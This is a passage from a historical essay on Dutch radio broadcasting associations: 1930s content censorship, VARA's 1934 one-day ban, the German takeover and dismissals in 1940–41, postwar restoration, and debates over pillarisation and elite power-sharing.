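In February 1933 sailors mutinied on De Zeven Provinciën, a Dutch warship in the East Indies. The government responded with several measures against the left at home. The defence ministry barred soldiers from belonging to certain left-wing organisations, and from 22 April a royal decree tightened the rules for radio. *Vrijheid links aangetast* quotes the additions, which banned any "direct, indirect or covert undermining" of religion, morality, authority or the nation's strength. Political talks could contain only a positive explanation of political principles. Broadcasts evidently meant for listeners in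 a friendly country were also banned if that country did not allow them.

Under the old standard, the commission had to name a danger. The new wording covered almost any criticism of a government, since somebody could always call it a covert undermining of authority. Under a strict reading, a VARA speaker could explain why socialists favoured public ownership, but not why the cabinet was wrong to cut wages. The commission had earlier made some exceptions during election campaigns, but these ended after 1933.

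On the day the rules took effect, the SDAP and the trade union federation NVV held a protest congress in the zoo at The Hague and passed a motion against the defence ministry's ban, but it changed nothing. *Links dweept in Hilversum met zwangere mannen*, a polemical Wynia's Week article about much later broadcasting rows, dates the authorities' ban on broadcasting the Internationale and other socialist songs to the same year. At about this time, a writer who worked for VARA complained that the censors now cut single lines from poems and sent a telegram to say which ones. One of the offending passages described comrades standing shoulder to shoulder in a time "heavy with revolt". The writer, who was very angry and may have exaggerated, said that any line with a word like "resistance" or "refuse" would be cut.

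The rules against insulting political opponents also protected the NSB, the Dutch national socialist movement. Sugiura adds that criticism of fascism in general also stayed off the air because the government did not want to provoke Germany. So for much of the 1930s, Dutch listeners could choose between several independent broadcasters, but none of them argued openly against Hitler.

### VARA's day of silence

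On 10 January 1934 Germany executed Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist whom a court in Leipzig had convicted of setting fire to the Reichstag. VARA reported the execution and then left a five-minute pause. The broadcast contained no offending sentence to cut, but the government punished VARA with a one-day broadcasting ban on Saturday 27 January.

The interior minister, J.A. de Wilde of the Anti-Revolutionary Party, offered VARA's hours for that day to AVRO and the NCRV. *De VARA wordt bestraft met uitzendverbod* reports that both turned them down "for sporting reasons". De Wilde told the Senate that this was a serious matter and no sport, that the two must not refuse again, and that if this continued the state would have to do the broadcasting itself.

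Both associations had reasons to accept. AVRO had lost half its airtime, largely to VARA, less than four years earlier, and in 1929 it had tried to get political talks banned altogether. Its supporters might well have liked the public campaign against VARA, which used the slogan "Politics out of the ether". The NCRV came from the same religious and political community as the minister. If rivals under a divided system always took what they could from one another, at least one of the two would have accepted.

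They may have thought it unsporting to profit from a competitor's punishment, but self-interest also gave them a reason to refuse the hours. All the associations held their hours under the same ministerial decree, so one that accepted a rival's hours from the minister would have found it hard to object if a later minister gave away its own. The NCRV had less to fear from this while an Anti-Revolutionary was minister, but his successor might come from another party.

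It also helped that refusing was easy, since each association only had to leave some hours unused and did not need to work with the others. Wijfjes, in his investigation of AVRO and its director, writes that the associations worked together only when strictly necessary to defend common interests, and hardly ever exchanged airtime. The 1930 magazine report from the National Library of New Zealand describes AVRO and the socialists joining forces after the censor had intervened against both of them, but nothing else in their relations at the time looks like an alliance.

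The refusal made it awkward for the government to silence one association, because no rival would fill the gap and make the evening sound normal. But it did not put VARA back on the air or give the minister a reason to stop checking VARA's programmes. De Wilde's threat also suggests that this kind of solidarity works only as long as the government has nobody else to fill the vacancy. De Wilde never created a state broadcaster, but the following year the government acquired most of the transmitter company, Nozema, which would have made creating one easier.

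### The freethinkers lose their licence

The VRO, by contrast, had been making regular programmes since 1930 and immediately ran into trouble with the commission. offshoreradio.info mentions cuts in a series of talks by Jan Hoving against hatred of Jews, and in a programme by Bart de Ligt on religion and atheism. The NSB campaigned against the "blasphemers" in its weekly, and its gangs disrupted a public meeting in Utrecht.

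Unlike other small broadcasters, the VRO never had its provisional licence made permanent, partly because the commission had so often objected to its broadcasts. A minister could therefore end the licence fairly easily, and in November 1936 De Wilde did so, with effect from the following 1 January. He reasoned that an association whose work aimed at the "destruction of religion" had no right to express itself by radio. He also thought that the VRO could not pursue its aims without breaking the rules, which was more or less true, since the 1933 rules forbade undermining religion.

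Catholic and CHU members of parliament applauded. The socialists and liberals had doubts, but there was nothing like the refusal of 1934. J.H. Scheps, a Christian socialist, wrote a protest without success. The freethinkers did not get their own radio time again until October 1967, when they received fifteen minutes a month.

VARA had defied the government at least as openly and kept its licence. The obvious difference is that VARA was much larger. It had one of the four equal shares of airtime and the backing of a large party, and taking it off the air permanently would have reopened the whole settlement of 1930. The VRO had only a small part of the 5% left for small broadcasters, and no other association depended on its survival. The division seems to have protected an association's place on the air roughly in proportion to its power.

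### Censoring oneself

The figures on refusals exclude anything the broadcasters removed before the commission saw it. *Sprekend kritiek* (Dera, 2017) quotes a letter by the critic Menno ter Braak that gives one example. In 1931 Ter Braak was due to give a talk on AVRO about Aldous Huxley's novel *Point Counter Point*. P.H. Ritter, who ran AVRO's book programme, cut two passages that were unflattering to Christianity and Jesus. Ter Braak pointed out that the insults were Huxley's, not his own. Ritter had already written to him that the censors would not notice the difference and would stop the talk.

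Ritter worked for the association with the least political programme of the four, and he was cutting a literary talk. Ter Braak hoped to print the full text in the magazine *Forum*, where it would have needed no prior approval, but it never appeared there.

*Radio onder restrictie* shows that broadcasters commonly adjusted their scripts to avoid trouble. Wijfjes went through the commission's dealings with them programme by programme, and found that the makers of light entertainment did this too, including those of AVRO's popular Tuesday variety show. Everyone was trying to avoid offence in a very broad sense. Both coarse language and radical politics could cause it, because either might stir listeners' emotions.

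VARA changed the most. In Wijfjes's account, it began the decade as a militant broadcaster, promoting class struggle and opposing the military, and grew steadily more moderate. The propagandists gradually lost influence to people who cared more about building a socialist culture for the movement's own members. He considers censorship a crucial cause of this change, though not the only one, and sees VARA as leading the way as the labour movement found its place in national life.

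It is hard to say how much of this the commission caused. VARA had its own reasons to make lighter programmes. WBS describes how, in the late 1920s, VARA rejected a merger with the party's education institute, partly because the merger would have brought it closer to the SDAP, and chose programmes less concerned with improving listeners than some socialist leaders wanted. The SDAP was also becoming more moderate in those years. A reviewer of the book argued that the commission's files are a poor guide to what the socialist movement was like. They record whatever offended the censors, and a different selection might have shown hope or fellowship. The files are a poor guide to change over time for the same reason, since if VARA learned what not to submit, its programmes would look milder in them whether or not its staff had changed their minds.

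Wijfjes also argues that people accepted the censorship so readily because the religious parties dominated politics and society in the 1920s and 1930s, so their ideas of decency passed for common sense. The reviewer was not fully persuaded, because the book itself reports a good deal of protest. VARA and the socialists fought the censorship fiercely, and some in the non-socialist press, among the liberals and even at the other broadcasters had doubts.

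The liberals are the most puzzling case, because they objected to censorship on principle but hardly resisted it. Wijfjes attributes this to their anger about the division of airtime and VARA's behaviour. The reviewer wanted a fuller explanation, because the liberals come across as influential enough for Wijfjes to speak of a liberal and religious state, but too weak to prevent a division of radio they hated.

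If Wijfjes is right about the liberals' motives, the division of airtime not only failed to prevent censorship but made it easier, by setting the two groups with the best reasons to oppose it against each other. The refusal of January 1934 shows that AVRO could set this rivalry aside when a rival's airtime was at stake, but the liberals mostly let the commission censor what a rival said on air.

### Hours and words

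Separate rules governed airtime and programme content, and only the rules on airtime were hard to change. All four large associations had an interest in keeping the decree of 1930, which survived for decades. No similar agreement protected what was broadcast. The government could rewrite the content standards by royal decree, as it did in April 1933, and the burden fell mostly on VARA, whose opponents controlled the commission. Nobody else could use VARA's hours, but VARA still needed permission for what it broadcast, while a socialist newspaper like *Het Volk* needed none.

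The claim that no single actor controlled Dutch radio is true only if each religious party is counted separately. Together, these parties held a majority on the commission and could spare the KRO and the NCRV while restricting every other broadcaster. Dividing the commission like the airtime, with a socialist member and a rule that refusals needed wide agreement, might have made such unequal treatment harder. Reymer had dismissed the need for such safeguards when VARA asked.

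According to Sugiura, the Dutch system of checks also helped the German occupiers bring radio under control smoothly. The commission went on approving radio talks into January 1941, eight months after the invasion, before the Germans took over the censorship directly.

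## What happened to the system under German occupation, and why was it restored?

German officials took control of Dutch radio on 15 May 1940, five days after the invasion. They let the associations keep making programmes under censorship for about ten months, then dissolved them, seized their property and replaced them with a single state broadcaster, the Nederlandsche Omroep. Dividing radio among several associations did little to prevent or slow this. But after the liberation, the same associations defeated a plan for one national broadcaster and regained their airtime in 1947.

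### One studio and one transmitter

Dutch army engineers blew up the Hilversum transmitter during the invasion, which left the country with one transmitter and halved the available airtime. Ernst Freudenberg, who led the German propaganda unit, had been preparing since March to take over Dutch radio. He started with AVRO because it had the largest following and the most modern studio. According to Wijfjes, his unit brought two weeks' worth of Dutch programmes on gramophone records, in case the associations could not or would not make new ones.

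Freudenberg didn't need the records, because AVRO was on the air again that same evening. His office, the Rundfunkbetreuungsstelle (RBS), told the associations that they could broadcast what they liked as long as it was not directed against Germany, Hitler or the German armed forces. They could even close the day with the Dutch national anthem. The RBS and the Dutch Control Commission censored programmes in advance. The directors had been submitting scripts to a censor for ten years, so they did not see this as a great change, and at first they were relieved. But a German diplomat took charge of the ANP, the agency that supplied the radio news bulletins, and on 16 May he had it dismiss all 23 of its Jewish employees.

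The associations feared the NSB most. On 15 May its leader, Anton Mussert, telephoned the AVRO studio and asked to address the nation. The head of programmes refused, and AVRO's director, Willem Vogt, later turned away a member of parliament who came to the door to ask again. The refusal worked because the occupier also wanted Mussert kept off the air. Most Dutch people hated the NSB, and Freudenberg did not want it to be the first thing they heard when radio returned.

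In November 1940, all the associations declined to report on a march through Amsterdam by the WA, the NSB's paramilitary wing. A reporter with Nazi sympathies, who formally worked for AVRO, covered it for the RBS instead. The RBS could use the associations' staff and equipment for such compulsory broadcasts, but the associations were not responsible for them. When AVRO and the NCRV declined to take over the hours VARA had forfeited in 1934, the minister had nobody else to fill them. In 1940 the Germans had a studio, a transmitter and at least one willing reporter, so they could broadcast even when the associations refused.

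### What the directors went along with

With half the airtime gone, the associations worried that members would leave while the wage bill stayed the same. The NCRV, which had the fewest staff, waited. The KRO dismissed everyone, including its directors, with three months' pay. VARA cut the lowest salaries by 10% and the highest by up to 50%. On 21 May AVRO ended the contracts of 17 freelance contributors to protect its permanent staff, a decision that has hurt Vogt's reputation ever since.

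Seven of the 17 were Jewish, including the football commentator Han Hollander, the children's choir leader Jacob Hamel and the conductor Albert van Raalte. The Germans murdered Hollander and Hamel at Sobibor in July 1943. Loe de Jong, the best-known Dutch historian of the war, wrote in the 1970s that Vogt had dismissed all of AVRO's Jewish contributors without compensation. Wijfjes shows this is wrong. By his count, which uses a broad definition, 22 Jewish people worked for AVRO, and the other 15 kept their positions for the time being. He thinks the main reason for the cuts was money, and he finds no evidence that Vogt was trying to please the Germans.

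Money probably explains why AVRO cut contracts, but it is less clear that it explains whose contracts it cut. Vogt said after the war that he had wanted to get prominent Jewish contributors "out of the danger zone", since Nazi propaganda had been attacking AVRO as a Jewish broadcaster. If so, their being Jewish did play a part in the decision, as Van Raalte maintained, even if Vogt meant to protect them. In 1941 he overstated how much these people had worked for AVRO so that they would qualify for a generous compensation scheme. This help came a year late, but it is hard to reconcile with the picture of him as an antisemite.

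Vogt's public statements in the summer of 1940 are harder to defend. He urged listeners to obey the German ban on foreign stations, and in a broadcast to the Dutch East Indies he called the Germans chivalrous opponents and magnanimous victors. He also wrote that the broadcaster of the future should speak with one voice for the general interest. He had said much the same since the 1920s, but now the Germans wanted a single broadcaster too. AVRO's chairman, Gustaaf de Clercq, later testified that Vogt was so attached to the idea that he was prepared to use the occupation to make AVRO the national broadcaster. Freudenberg remembered Vogt as reserved and said he cooperated only when asked. Both witnesses had reasons to slant their testimony, since De Clercq had himself signed a merger proposal to the Germans and Freudenberg was awaiting trial.

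VARA had much more to fear from the Nazis and strongly opposed them. On 20 July the occupation authorities put it under Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, a fanatical national socialist with authority over the Marxist parties. Four days later its chairman, Arend de Vries, told listeners that the "cobweb" of the free play of social forces had been swept away, and that only an obstacle to a better society had collapsed. The directors argued about how far to go, but most wanted to adapt to avoid leaving the staff and the organisation to Rost van Tonningen.

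The KRO's board reasoned similarly, and chose George Bosman, who secretly sympathised with the NSB, to deal with the RBS. In June an NCRV board member found the Germans "correct". Vogt probably said more than he needed to, and AVRO and the KRO went furthest in adapting their programmes. But all four large associations had decided that keeping their organisations going was worth a good deal of cooperation. Vogt still defended this in 1972, when he told the journalist Dick Verkijk that the aim had been to keep the "instrument".

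### The plan to put Vogt in charge

At first the associations were useful to the Germans, because they had listeners and the NSB had very few. In June 1940 Mussert told the clergyman Ekering to set up a national broadcaster for him. It attracted only about 10,000 supporters, and in August the RBS refused it airtime. AVRO, by comparison, lost about a tenth of its members in 1940 but still had more than 150,000. An RBS memorandum of 9 August concluded that the best way to influence programmes was through one of the existing organisations.

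That arrangement was already temporary. Heinrich Glasmeier, the head of the German state broadcaster, had visited on 3 August and wanted a Dutch state broadcaster on the same model, funded by a tax on radio sets. Freudenberg soon adopted this goal. Other officials wanted more political programmes and a larger role for the NSB, which got two 15-minute slots a week in the autumn. In October, the associations learned that they had until the end of November to produce a merger plan themselves.

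The broadcasters could not agree on a plan. AVRO and the KRO wanted to move quickly, the NCRV preferred to wait, and VARA asked for guarantees against Nazi propaganda. De Clercq and the KRO's chairman signed a letter of 25 November from the broadcasters' joint office, the Centraal Bureau, proposing a merged broadcaster that would meet "the demands of this time", with Vogt as director-general and Bosman as his deputy. The NCRV and VARA said they had known nothing about the letter and called it a complete capitulation.

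After two days of quarrelling, the associations settled on a weaker version. It gave them a say over programmes that touched on their convictions, dropped Bosman, no longer insisted on Vogt, and divided the management among 13 people from the different associations. VARA had meanwhile promised Rost van Tonningen it would support a rival candidate, Antoine Dubois, the director of the transmitter company Nozema. VARA also wanted Vogt to rule out broadcasts against the royal family or the Jews, but he promised only to respect the existing rules on airtime and content.

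None of this affected the outcome. By 26 November German officials had already drawn up the protocol for appointing Dubois, and on 12 December the new propaganda department, run by an NSB member, gave him the job of merging the associations, which in practice meant liquidating them.

### The Nederlandsche Omroep

The authorities took the associations' studios, equipment and savings. AVRO alone had about 2.5 million guilders in capital. A compulsory fee of nine guilders a year on each radio set replaced members' contributions, so the new broadcaster did not need their support. Vogt and the other directors also lost their seats on Nozema's board. The associations kept their programme guides until December 1941.

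Sources disagree about when the Nederlandsche Omroep was founded. Hemels gives 12 March 1941. Wijfjes gives 1 April and writes that the associations could make programmes until the end of March, with Dubois in overall charge. A list of radio talks about books, *Radioprogramma's, boeken betreffende*, fits the earlier date slightly better, since it puts the changeover in March and starts with a talk on the 13th. Perhaps the new organisation was formally founded on 12 March and took over the work on 1 April. The compensation scheme for staff who left also counted from 1 April.

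Few employees left; of about a thousand, roughly a hundred asked for compensation because they had conscientious objections to national socialism. On the archbishop's advice, the KRO urged its reporters and announcers not to transfer to the new broadcaster, but as far as Wijfjes could establish, none of them complied. Applicants had to declare that they were of "Aryan blood". Fifteen Jewish musicians stayed in the radio orchestras because the conductors did not want to lose them, but the new broadcaster dismissed them too in June 1941. Its managers wanted listeners to hear familiar voices while NSB members gradually moved into the senior posts.

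In December the head of the propaganda department wrote to thank Vogt for his services. He added that Vogt must be satisfied to see his goal of one general Dutch broadcaster achieved.

### Did separate associations slow the takeover?

The events of 1940 and 1941 give little support to the claim that a divided system is hard to take over. The Germans gained control of broadcast content in a single day. They took longer to abolish the associations, mostly because they disagreed among themselves and found the existing broadcasters useful. Wijfjes notes that they still removed the pre-war organisations from broadcasting sooner than from sport, culture or the press.

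One reason is that the division covered programmes but hardly any of the equipment. Several associations depended on one working transmitter, so the occupier needed only that and a studio. Separate transmitters would have given the Germans more buildings to occupy, but would hardly have stopped them. The division might have helped more if each association could have withheld something the occupier could not replace. Perhaps the only such thing was its members' trust, and the directors were afraid to test that by closing down.

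Rivalry also weakened the associations. AVRO saw a chance to undo its defeat of 1930, and VARA preferred Dubois to Vogt. Wijfjes thinks their competition made the Germans more determined to create a state broadcaster, although he also writes that the decision had in effect been made by August. The associations would therefore probably have lost even if they had been united, though perhaps a little later or on better terms.

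The quarrels were useful in one way, because objections from the NCRV and VARA stopped the associations from jointly offering to run a broadcaster under Vogt that would meet "the demands of this time". Because the Germans then dissolved them, the associations did not spend the next four years making Nazi programmes under their own names. That probably made it easier to bring them back. After the war the government purged newspaper companies and titles, but in broadcasting it purged only individuals.

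### A federation in Vogt's house

Although the associations had been dissolved, their former leaders met regularly from 1943 with politicians from the banned parties, sometimes at Vogt's home in Blaricum. These meetings led to the Federation of Broadcasting Associations, which Hemels dates to 15 May 1944. Jan Broeksz of VARA led it and Vogt was its secretary. Vogt had given up hope of making AVRO the national broadcaster and now believed that it could return only together with its old rivals. The federation proposed that the associations cooperate much more closely, especially on technical matters, but that each still make its own programmes independently.

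The VPRO stayed out because, as *Het Nederlandse omroepwezen in hoofdtrekken geschetst* explains, it wanted to reorganise radio along national lines and the others would not accept that.

The government in exile in London and several political parties wanted a "breakthrough" (*doorbraak*), an end to the rigid divisions of pre-war society, and a national broadcaster was central to it. Supporters argued that war and occupation had brought the Dutch closer together, and pointed to the conversations that leading figures from different groups had had while the Germans held them hostage. Some broadcasting staff agreed for more practical reasons. In September 1944 employees of the Nederlandsche Omroep formed an organisation that complained about the old associations' poor working conditions and the money they wasted on separate facilities. Opponents of restoration also argued that fragmentation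 had given the Germans a free hand. Dubois and a colleague had a complete plan for a national broadcaster ready that autumn.

Supporters of a unified broadcaster had a good argument, but some of them were poorly placed to make it. Wijfjes points out that the staff organisation described the aims of radio in almost the same words as the Nazi broadcaster had, and Dubois had liquidated the associations on German authority. Vogt and his allies believed the unified broadcaster had stolen their property, so they could present restoring the old system as the return of stolen goods.

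### From Herrijzend Nederland to the NRU

In the liberated south, radio restarted at the end of 1944 as Radio Herrijzend Nederland ("Netherlands Rising Again"). It belonged to the Military Authority, the temporary army administration, which did not want the associations back. On 8 May 1945, days after the liberation of the rest of the country, its staff moved into the AVRO studio. Vogt and other leaders of the federation were already there and had to leave, "under protest and yielding to force".

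Prime Minister Willem Schermerhorn set out the government's position in a radio speech on 27 July. He said that nearly everyone would call a broadcaster national if it did justice to all religious and social currents. He then asked whether the old associations were still the best channel for those currents, and his wording strongly suggested that he thought they were not. He also announced a transitional foundation with the associations represented on its board. The foundation took over from Herrijzend Nederland in January 1946. According to Hemels, the attempt that failed in these years was to create a national broadcaster modelled on the BBC.

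Much of the fight took place in the purge of people who had behaved badly in the war. The federation itself had asked for a commission to examine its leaders. In August 1945 that commission declared Vogt, the KRO's director Paul Speet and the NCRV's chairman unfit to lead a broadcaster. It had heard only five people and relied heavily on an anonymous report, which Dubois's colleague had written in consultation with him. In August 1946 a second, much more thorough commission reprimanded Vogt and Speet but let them return, and rejected Dubois. Vogt's opponents had apparently expected a mild verdict and taken similar charges to a prosecutor, who had him arrested three days before the commission reported. Detectives interviewed more than sixty witnesses, and the prosecutor dropped the case in March 1948.

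VARA and the KRO also held purges of their own, and each removed its wartime chairman. AVRO held none, and its whole board and management returned except for two men who had died.

The purges weakened the associations' leadership for a while but left the organisations intact. The associations resumed recruiting and relaunched their programme guides, and the figures Hemels collected show how well they did.

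| Association | Members in 1939 | 1947 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 197,000 | 86,000 | 285,000 |
| KRO | 161,000 | 85,000 | 275,000 |
| NCRV | 126,000 | 101,000 | 240,000 |
| VARA | 109,000 | 101,000 | 210,000 |

VARA, which had been under the harshest supervision, had regained almost all its pre-war members by 1947. This is good evidence that associations with loyal members could be rebuilt, even after six years without their property. Loyalty may not fully explain the recovery, since some people presumably joined for the programme guide.

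The table also shows that members did not win the fight by themselves. The four associations had about 373,000 members in 1947, compared with 593,000 before the war, and the government had already given way by then. The decisive change was probably political. In July 1946 Jos Gielen of the Catholic People's Party became the minister responsible for radio. His party was new in name but wanted to restore many of the pre-war arrangements, and in December he promised the associations their right to make programmes again. The associations needed members to be credible, but they also needed a friendly party in government. De Jong was surprised by how quickly they recovered, and thought they had no right to after their compliance in 1940 and 1941. He had worked for the Dutch government's radio station in London during the war, so he was not a neutral observer. His objection is fair, but the associations'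 members had not required them to earn their recovery.

On 1 March 1947 the broadcasters that had held airtime before the war got it back. The VPRO re-established itself as an association once the national plan had failed. In return for the airtime, the associations pooled their studios, equipment, orchestras, and music and record libraries in a joint body, the Nederlandse Radio Unie (NRU). Hemels writes that they founded it under government pressure, while *Het Nederlandse omroepwezen in hoofdtrekken geschetst* calls it voluntary. Both may be partly right, since the federation had proposed sharing technical services. The NRU also made a joint programme, which took up about 8% of the airtime, roughly half the share that the 1930 decree had reserved for such a programme. The associations' chairmen chaired the NRU in turn, and each association still decided its own programmes.

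## Whom did the system leave out, and who ruled inside the associations?

According to Hemels, newcomers had no way into the system from March 1947, when the established broadcasters got their airtime back, until 1 December 1965, and the communists didn't even get the short broadcasts that the government allowed other political parties. Small boards made the decisions inside the large associations. The KRO's supporters had no legal rights within the organisation. VARA's members had a stronger formal position, but there is little sign that they used it against the directors.

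### Groups without a microphone

Some workers thought VARA was too moderate. In 1929 the NAS, a revolutionary trade union federation, founded its own broadcaster, the ROVA. *De Radio Omroep-Vereeniging voor Arbeiders (ROVA)* (2004) describes how the religious politicians who governed the country blocked the ROVA, partly through repression. Revolutionary socialists had no means of starting an alternative, and they had less and less to listen to as VARA's programmes grew milder in the 1930s.

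The government gave political parties their own airtime on radio from 1959 and on television from 1962. The Communist Party (CPN) had seats in parliament but was the only party that got none of this time before 1965. *De CPN en de zendtijd voor politieke partijen* (2004) uses the archives of the cabinet and the domestic security service (BVD) to explain the change. The BVD had supplied much of the case against the communists, but ministers became more pragmatic in the mid-1960s. The article attributes their pragmatism less to purely political events than to a change in political culture that television had helped cause. By 1975 the CPN was one of thirteen parties with airtime.

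Humanists did somewhat better. A small humanist and idealist broadcaster, HIRO, shared the 5% that the 1930 decree left for minor licence holders. By 1975 the Humanist League had airtime, and so did the freethinkers, whose broadcaster had lost its licence in the 1930s. But after the war the churches received airtime of their own, in addition to what the KRO and the NCRV already had, and the Catholic Church asked the KRO to make its programmes.

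The NSB had no broadcaster either. Anton Mussert and a colleague founded it in December 1931, a year and a half after the decree had divided the hours. It is unclear whether the party formally applied for airtime before the war, but in May 1940 Mussert still had to telephone AVRO to ask for a microphone. The division of airtime included no rule against fascists as such. It favoured the groups that already had a place in 1930. This kept out dangerous latecomers, which many people would count in the system's favour, but it also kept out harmless ones.

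After 1965 new groups could apply for airtime. The entertainment broadcaster TROS and the evangelical EO were admitted, but Hemels counts 20 other associations, foundations and similar groups that applied without success between 1966 and 1975, so only about one applicant in eleven succeeded. He doesn't give the reasons for each refusal, but the membership threshold was an obvious obstacle, and the government raised it in 1974 as more groups asked for airtime. Applicants had to recruit enough members before they had broadcast anything, and presumably without a full programme guide to sell, since only the broadcasting associations could get the complete listings.

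A conservative Catholic broadcaster was founded in 1971 for people who thought the KRO had abandoned its purpose. In early 1975 it had about 8,000 members, too few even for the old threshold of 15,000.

Ministers preferred to give small groups a place in joint programmes. NOS made a television programme called *Zienswijze* ("Point of View"), in which all kinds of groups could speak without having airtime of their own. This provided a little internal pluralism, but NOS chose the speakers. Hemels's list for January 1975 has 36 holders of airtime, but the seven associations and NOS filled about 96% of the radio hours.

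### The KRO and the bishops

The Catholic bishops helped found the KRO from the start. In April 1925, at the bishops' suggestion, the boards of local Catholic radio societies met and set up a national federation. A year later, again at the bishops' request, the large Catholic organisations discussed the broadcaster's legal form and chose a foundation. Unlike an association, a foundation under Dutch law has no members with defined rights and duties, only a board and possibly donors.

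Lambertus Perquin, the priest who had led the campaign for Catholic radio, became the KRO's first chairman in April 1926. The KRO had a four-person executive and a larger general board. Perquin said the board represented every rank and class through people educated enough to lead in cultural matters. Ordinary Catholics, such as dockworkers, might have had a representative on it, but they had no vote in choosing one. The KRO did not have a lay chairman until 1961.

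Hemels, who is sympathetic to the KRO and used notes by its archivist, admits that its contact with supporters was weak. Contact first ran through delegates of the radio societies, which mostly served to recruit more supporters. In 1931 the bishops replaced them with five diocesan federations. These also failed, and were followed by diocesan contact committees, to which local action groups sent members. From 1939 the KRO's spiritual adviser held the title of episcopal commissioner and sat on the board without a vote.

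The structure of the KRO's board stayed the same for 47 years. The new general board that met in August 1973 had 45 members: the chairman, the episcopal commissioner, 15 delegates of Catholic organisations, 14 from the diocesan committees and 14 elected by the staff. They chose six of the seven members of the executive, two each from the organisations, the staff and the supporters. Hemels calls this a serious attempt at democracy, and it was, though supporters got less than a third of the seats on the general board, the same number as the staff.

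### VARA and the party

VARA was legally a membership association and was fairly independent of the SDAP. According to WBS, Koos Vorrink, a leading socialist with mixed feelings about the broadcaster, conceded that it had become the movement's pet child.

The ties that did exist were mostly personal. In *Verzuiling, pacificatie en kentering in de Nederlandse politiek* (1968), the Dutch version of his book *The Politics of Accommodation*, the political scientist Lijphart examined who sat on the boards of parties, unions, employers' and farmers' organisations, broadcasters, newspapers and universities around 1962. In the Catholic and Protestant pillars, every important organisation, including the broadcasters, shared leaders with others. Informal ties were as strong among the socialists. AVRO, by contrast, shared no leaders with the liberal party. Lijphart found only one person who held posts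 in two pillars at once, a Catholic senator who taught at the state agricultural college because there was no Catholic one.

This makes it hard to say who could remove a director. Some newspapers had clear rules. For a long time the congress of the Labour Party, the SDAP's successor, appointed and dismissed the editor of *Het Vrije Volk*. If the managers and editors of the Catholic *De Maasbode* disagreed on a Catholic question, they had to follow the bishop of Haarlem. At a broadcaster that was an association, a general meeting would normally have the last word on the board. The KRO had no such meeting, so unhappy supporters had to persuade the board, the Catholic organisations or the bishops.

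VARA and the KRO each removed a chairman after the war, but only as part of the purges. Willem Vogt returned to AVRO despite his conduct in 1940. AVRO's members may have liked him, or they may have had little practical means of removing him.

### Keeping the peace at the top

Lijphart wanted to explain why such a divided country was so stable. Political scientists commonly thought that a democracy needed overlapping memberships. A Catholic in a mixed trade union, for example, has friends on both sides of a religious dispute and so has a reason to be moderate. Dutch pillars kept people apart, so by that reasoning the country should have been unstable. Daalder recalls an American colleague telling him, "You know, your country theoretically cannot exist" (*State formation, parties and democracy*, 2011).

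Lijphart begins his explanation with the leaders, who saw the danger and acted to prevent it. He calls this a self-denying prophecy. The leaders bargained across the pillars in the settlement of 1917 and afterwards. Lijphart thinks it helped that their followers had little contact with other pillars, because groups with incompatible beliefs are less likely to quarrel if they seldom meet. The followers were also loyal and mostly passive, so leaders could make concessions without losing them. No pillar could hope to rule alone, since even the largest, the Catholic one, contained only about a third of the population.

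He describes seven unwritten rules that made the bargaining easier. The leaders treated politics as business, negotiated in private and shared out money and posts in proportion to each group's size. They also tried not to defeat a minority outright on a matter of principle. In 1960 and 1964, most parties wanted to allow football pools, which orthodox Protestants opposed on religious grounds. The majority had enough votes to ignore them, but it still limited the stakes and set a fairly low top prize.

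Radio only partly fits Lijphart's account. He gives airtime as an example of proportional sharing, roughly by membership. Airtime was clearly not proportional in 1930, as AVRO complained. By 1965 the four large associations had between 385,000 and 567,000 members each, so equal shares had become roughly proportional without anyone adjusting them. The followers were not always passive either, as AVRO's 1930 demonstration showed. The Control Commission, which had no socialist member, looks even less like bargaining among all the pillars.

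The theory fits the years after 1947 better. In *Kentering in de Nederlandse politiek*, Lijphart (1969) acknowledges that it describes an ideal type. Many of the joint bodies developed only gradually, and no cabinet ever included all the large parties.

Daalder disputes the order of events. He thinks that Dutch elites had centuries of practice in compromise, and that the pillars built most of their organisations after the settlement of 1917. On this view, the leaders' deals helped to create strong pillars more than they responded to them. Radio membership figures give his view some support. Between 1930 and 1939 the KRO's membership doubled and the NCRV's grew by 80%, while AVRO, which had just lost half its hours, grew by only 9%. Airtime can't explain all of this, because many more people were buying radios, but it probably helped associations to recruit members from the communities they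 claimed to represent.

### The cartel objection

If leaders bargain in private and their followers obey, a country with many groups may have only a handful of rulers. Lijphart himself wrote in 1969 of a "cartel" of elites. *De pacificatietheorie en haar critici* (Lijphart, 1987) reviews later objections by others. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington thought such a system should be called an oligarchy and amounted to a conspiracy of elites. Van Schendelen, a Dutch critic, suspected that the leaders benefited from the divisions, because people would go on needing them if they only partly solved the problems of a divided society.

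The main reply to the charge of oligarchy is that each leader depended on a following that could shrink. Catholic politicians had to keep both workers and employers on their side, which made them more moderate. Lijphart describes the pressure from followers as mostly potential, something leaders always had to bear in mind. But he also writes that it never restricted them very much, so the reply is rather weak.

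By 1987 he was more confident. He pointed out that the political scientist Robert Dahl had ranked 114 countries by how democratic they were, with the Netherlands in the top group, and that British cabinets also made their decisions in secret. He argued that if Dutch leaders had cared only about their own survival, they would have done better to stir up hostility than to risk compromises. These are reasonable answers about the country as a whole, but they don't help much with the KRO, because a country can have free elections while unelected people run its broadcasters.

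Voters did eventually leave the large parties. The five largest had the support of 85.5% of the electorate in 1959, but only 72.7% in 1967. Proportional representation made leaving worthwhile, because a new party, Democrats 66, could enter parliament at its first attempt.

Before December 1965, radio listeners could not help to start a rival association. An unhappy Catholic could stop paying the KRO or listen to another association, but even listening elsewhere could be a sin, since in 1954 the bishops forbade Catholics to listen regularly to VARA.

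Losing members also did an association less harm than the reply suggests. It reduced the association's income, but until 1965 it did not reduce its airtime, and later an association could lose many members without falling below the threshold for its share. Conservatives attacked the KRO in the early 1970s, and a prominent Catholic politician, Piet Steenkamp, resigned his membership because he found its current affairs programme *Echo* one-sidedly left-wing. Between 1972 and 1974 the KRO's membership fell from 547,000 to 530,000, still far above the 400,000 it needed for the largest share of airtime.

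Dividing power among groups limits what the leaders of one group can do to another. It did so in November 1940, when the chairmen of AVRO and the KRO offered the Germans a merged broadcaster and the NCRV and VARA objected. But the objections came from other directors. The associations' members had no say, although it would have been hard to consult them under occupation.

To divide power among listeners, the system would have had to let them vote on who ran their association, or at least make it easy to start another. Daalder similarly distinguishes power-sharing among elites from democracy, and notes that a country can have either without the other. Even the broadcasting elections that the Nagel commission proposed in 1972 would have let voters decide only how much airtime each association got, not who ran the association.

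## Did the division give listeners more variety?

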